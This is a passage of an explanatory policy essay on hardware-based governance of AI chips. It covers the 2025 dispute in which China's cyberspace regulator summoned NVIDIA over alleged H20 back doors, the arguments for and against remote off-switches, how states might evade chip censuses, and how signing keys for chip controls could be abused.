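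The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a three-year public research programme, costing about $30 million, to develop such hardware in the open. The programme would aim to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which companies could then turn into products.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

None of these arrangements existed when China challenged NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with US export limits. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It also mentioned US lawmakers' calls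 for tracking on exported chips (TRT World, 2025). It required NVIDIA to explain the security risks and submit supporting material (China Daily, 2025, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*).

NVIDIA replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post within a week, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published the post in English and Chinese.

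Neither side gave outsiders evidence they could test. The regulator publicly relied on other people's statements, and NVIDIA's post includes no source code, design file or audit report. Researchers have demonstrated location checks on the H100, which makes the claim about tracking partly plausible but does not show that the H20 had such a check, let alone a remote off-switch.

To settle the matter, Chinese experts would have needed the firmware's source code, the chip's design, and sample chips to take apart. NVIDIA would have been very unlikely to hand these over, and the US government might not have allowed it. Even if the experts had found no problems, their result would have covered only the current firmware, since NVIDIA could sign an update with new functions later.

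A Chinese operator can defend itself more easily by keeping the chips off the internet and refusing updates. This blocks remote commands, but not a hidden timer or a trigger concealed in ordinary data. The operator also has to do without security fixes.

### The argument over built-in off-switches

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* was also aimed at American policymakers who want a way to disable chips remotely. It argues that an off-switch creates a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. NVIDIA's GPUs also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so a hacker who gained control of an off-switch could do great harm. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and industry worked together to remove the danger, and the post argues that a built-in off-switch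 would deliberately add a new one.

NVIDIA cites the Clipper chip as a historical example. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and it damaged users' confidence. NVIDIA also rejects comparing a hardware off-switch to the features that let people locate or wipe their phones remotely, because the phone's owner controls those features. It says an off-switch is more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

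*The Chip Security Act*, a reply from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, defends only location checks. It argues that software is neither a back door nor a kill switch if the owner controls it and it can't affect the chip's work. The group opposes kill switches too and says the bill doesn't require them, so its reply doesn't answer NVIDIA's main objection.

Supporters of enforcement answer more directly. The Institute for Progress wants an open design that independent researchers can search for back doors, unlike the Clipper chip, whose design was secret. It also argues that chips with built-in guarantees could make broad exports safer. Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips, so most of the equipment NVIDIA lists should be unaffected. They expect governments to impose some form of oversight anyway if AI comes to be seen as being as dangerous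 as nuclear technology, and argue that flexHEG could make that oversight more private and more open to other countries' scrutiny.

NVIDIA has a strong case against a control that is secret or depends on a single key. Publishing the design and requiring several signatures would address much of this objection. But these measures don't protect against a bug shared by every copy of the off-switch, and nobody has yet shown that a large fleet of AI chips can have such a switch without that risk.

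### Older chips and chips made outside the agreement

A state could evade any of these schemes by using chips without governance features. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of older chips, based on manufacturers' records and export files. Inspectors would make random visits to the registered chips, and some owners could have theirs retrofitted with flexHEG. The agreement could also limit the size of clusters built from ordinary chips. Consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt.

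A census could find most chips because a fairly small number of large companies own them, but even a small gap matters. Harack and colleagues cite a count of 3.76 million data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone. If a census missed 1% of those and one state held all the missing chips, that state would have 37,600, enough to reach the EU's training threshold in about three days. Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing. CAIS Action Fund gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 but doesn't explain where the number comes from.

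Governments can also help companies hide chips, and Aarne and Petrie accept that nobody could rule out secret state data centres. They expect intelligence agencies to look for them, for example by studying satellite images of unexplained buildings and noticing when AI researchers change their habits. Agencies have helped nuclear inspectors find undeclared sites in the same way.

A country with its own chip factories could also leave the agreement and make unrestricted chips. The other parties would have some warning, because making enough chips to matter takes time. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that governing AI through hardware will probably require an institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and will have to deal with older hardware during the transition. Such a body could keep the chip register and send inspectors, but it would need access to factories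 in every country that makes advanced chips.

### Abuse of the signing keys

Whoever controls the keys could use them for purposes unrelated to AI safety. A government that issues operating licences could withhold them from a newspaper or an opposition party. A group of states could slow a competitor's chips and call it a safety measure. Attestation would not detect this misuse, because every signature would be valid.

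Aarne and Petrie's main protection is to use different signing rules for permissions and restrictions. A new restriction would need signatures from all the approving states, while an operating licence would need only one. The states could then switch off a company's chips only if all of them refused it a licence. But one friendly government could license a smuggler's chips, so this protection would weaken export controls.

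Another proposal would guarantee a minimum set of permitted uses that no later rule could remove. Small clusters could always run any program, and a workload the authorities had once approved, such as running a particular safe model, would stay permitted. It is uncertain whether chips can enforce limits on future rules, because a later update might achieve a forbidden result in a way the limits don't cover.

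Chips that only report give the key holders much less power. The owner knows what each report contains and can refuse to send it, although refusing may bring sanctions or an inspection. Rivals that fear each other's control more than they fear slow enforcement therefore have a good reason to begin with reporting and leave off-switches out of the first agreement.
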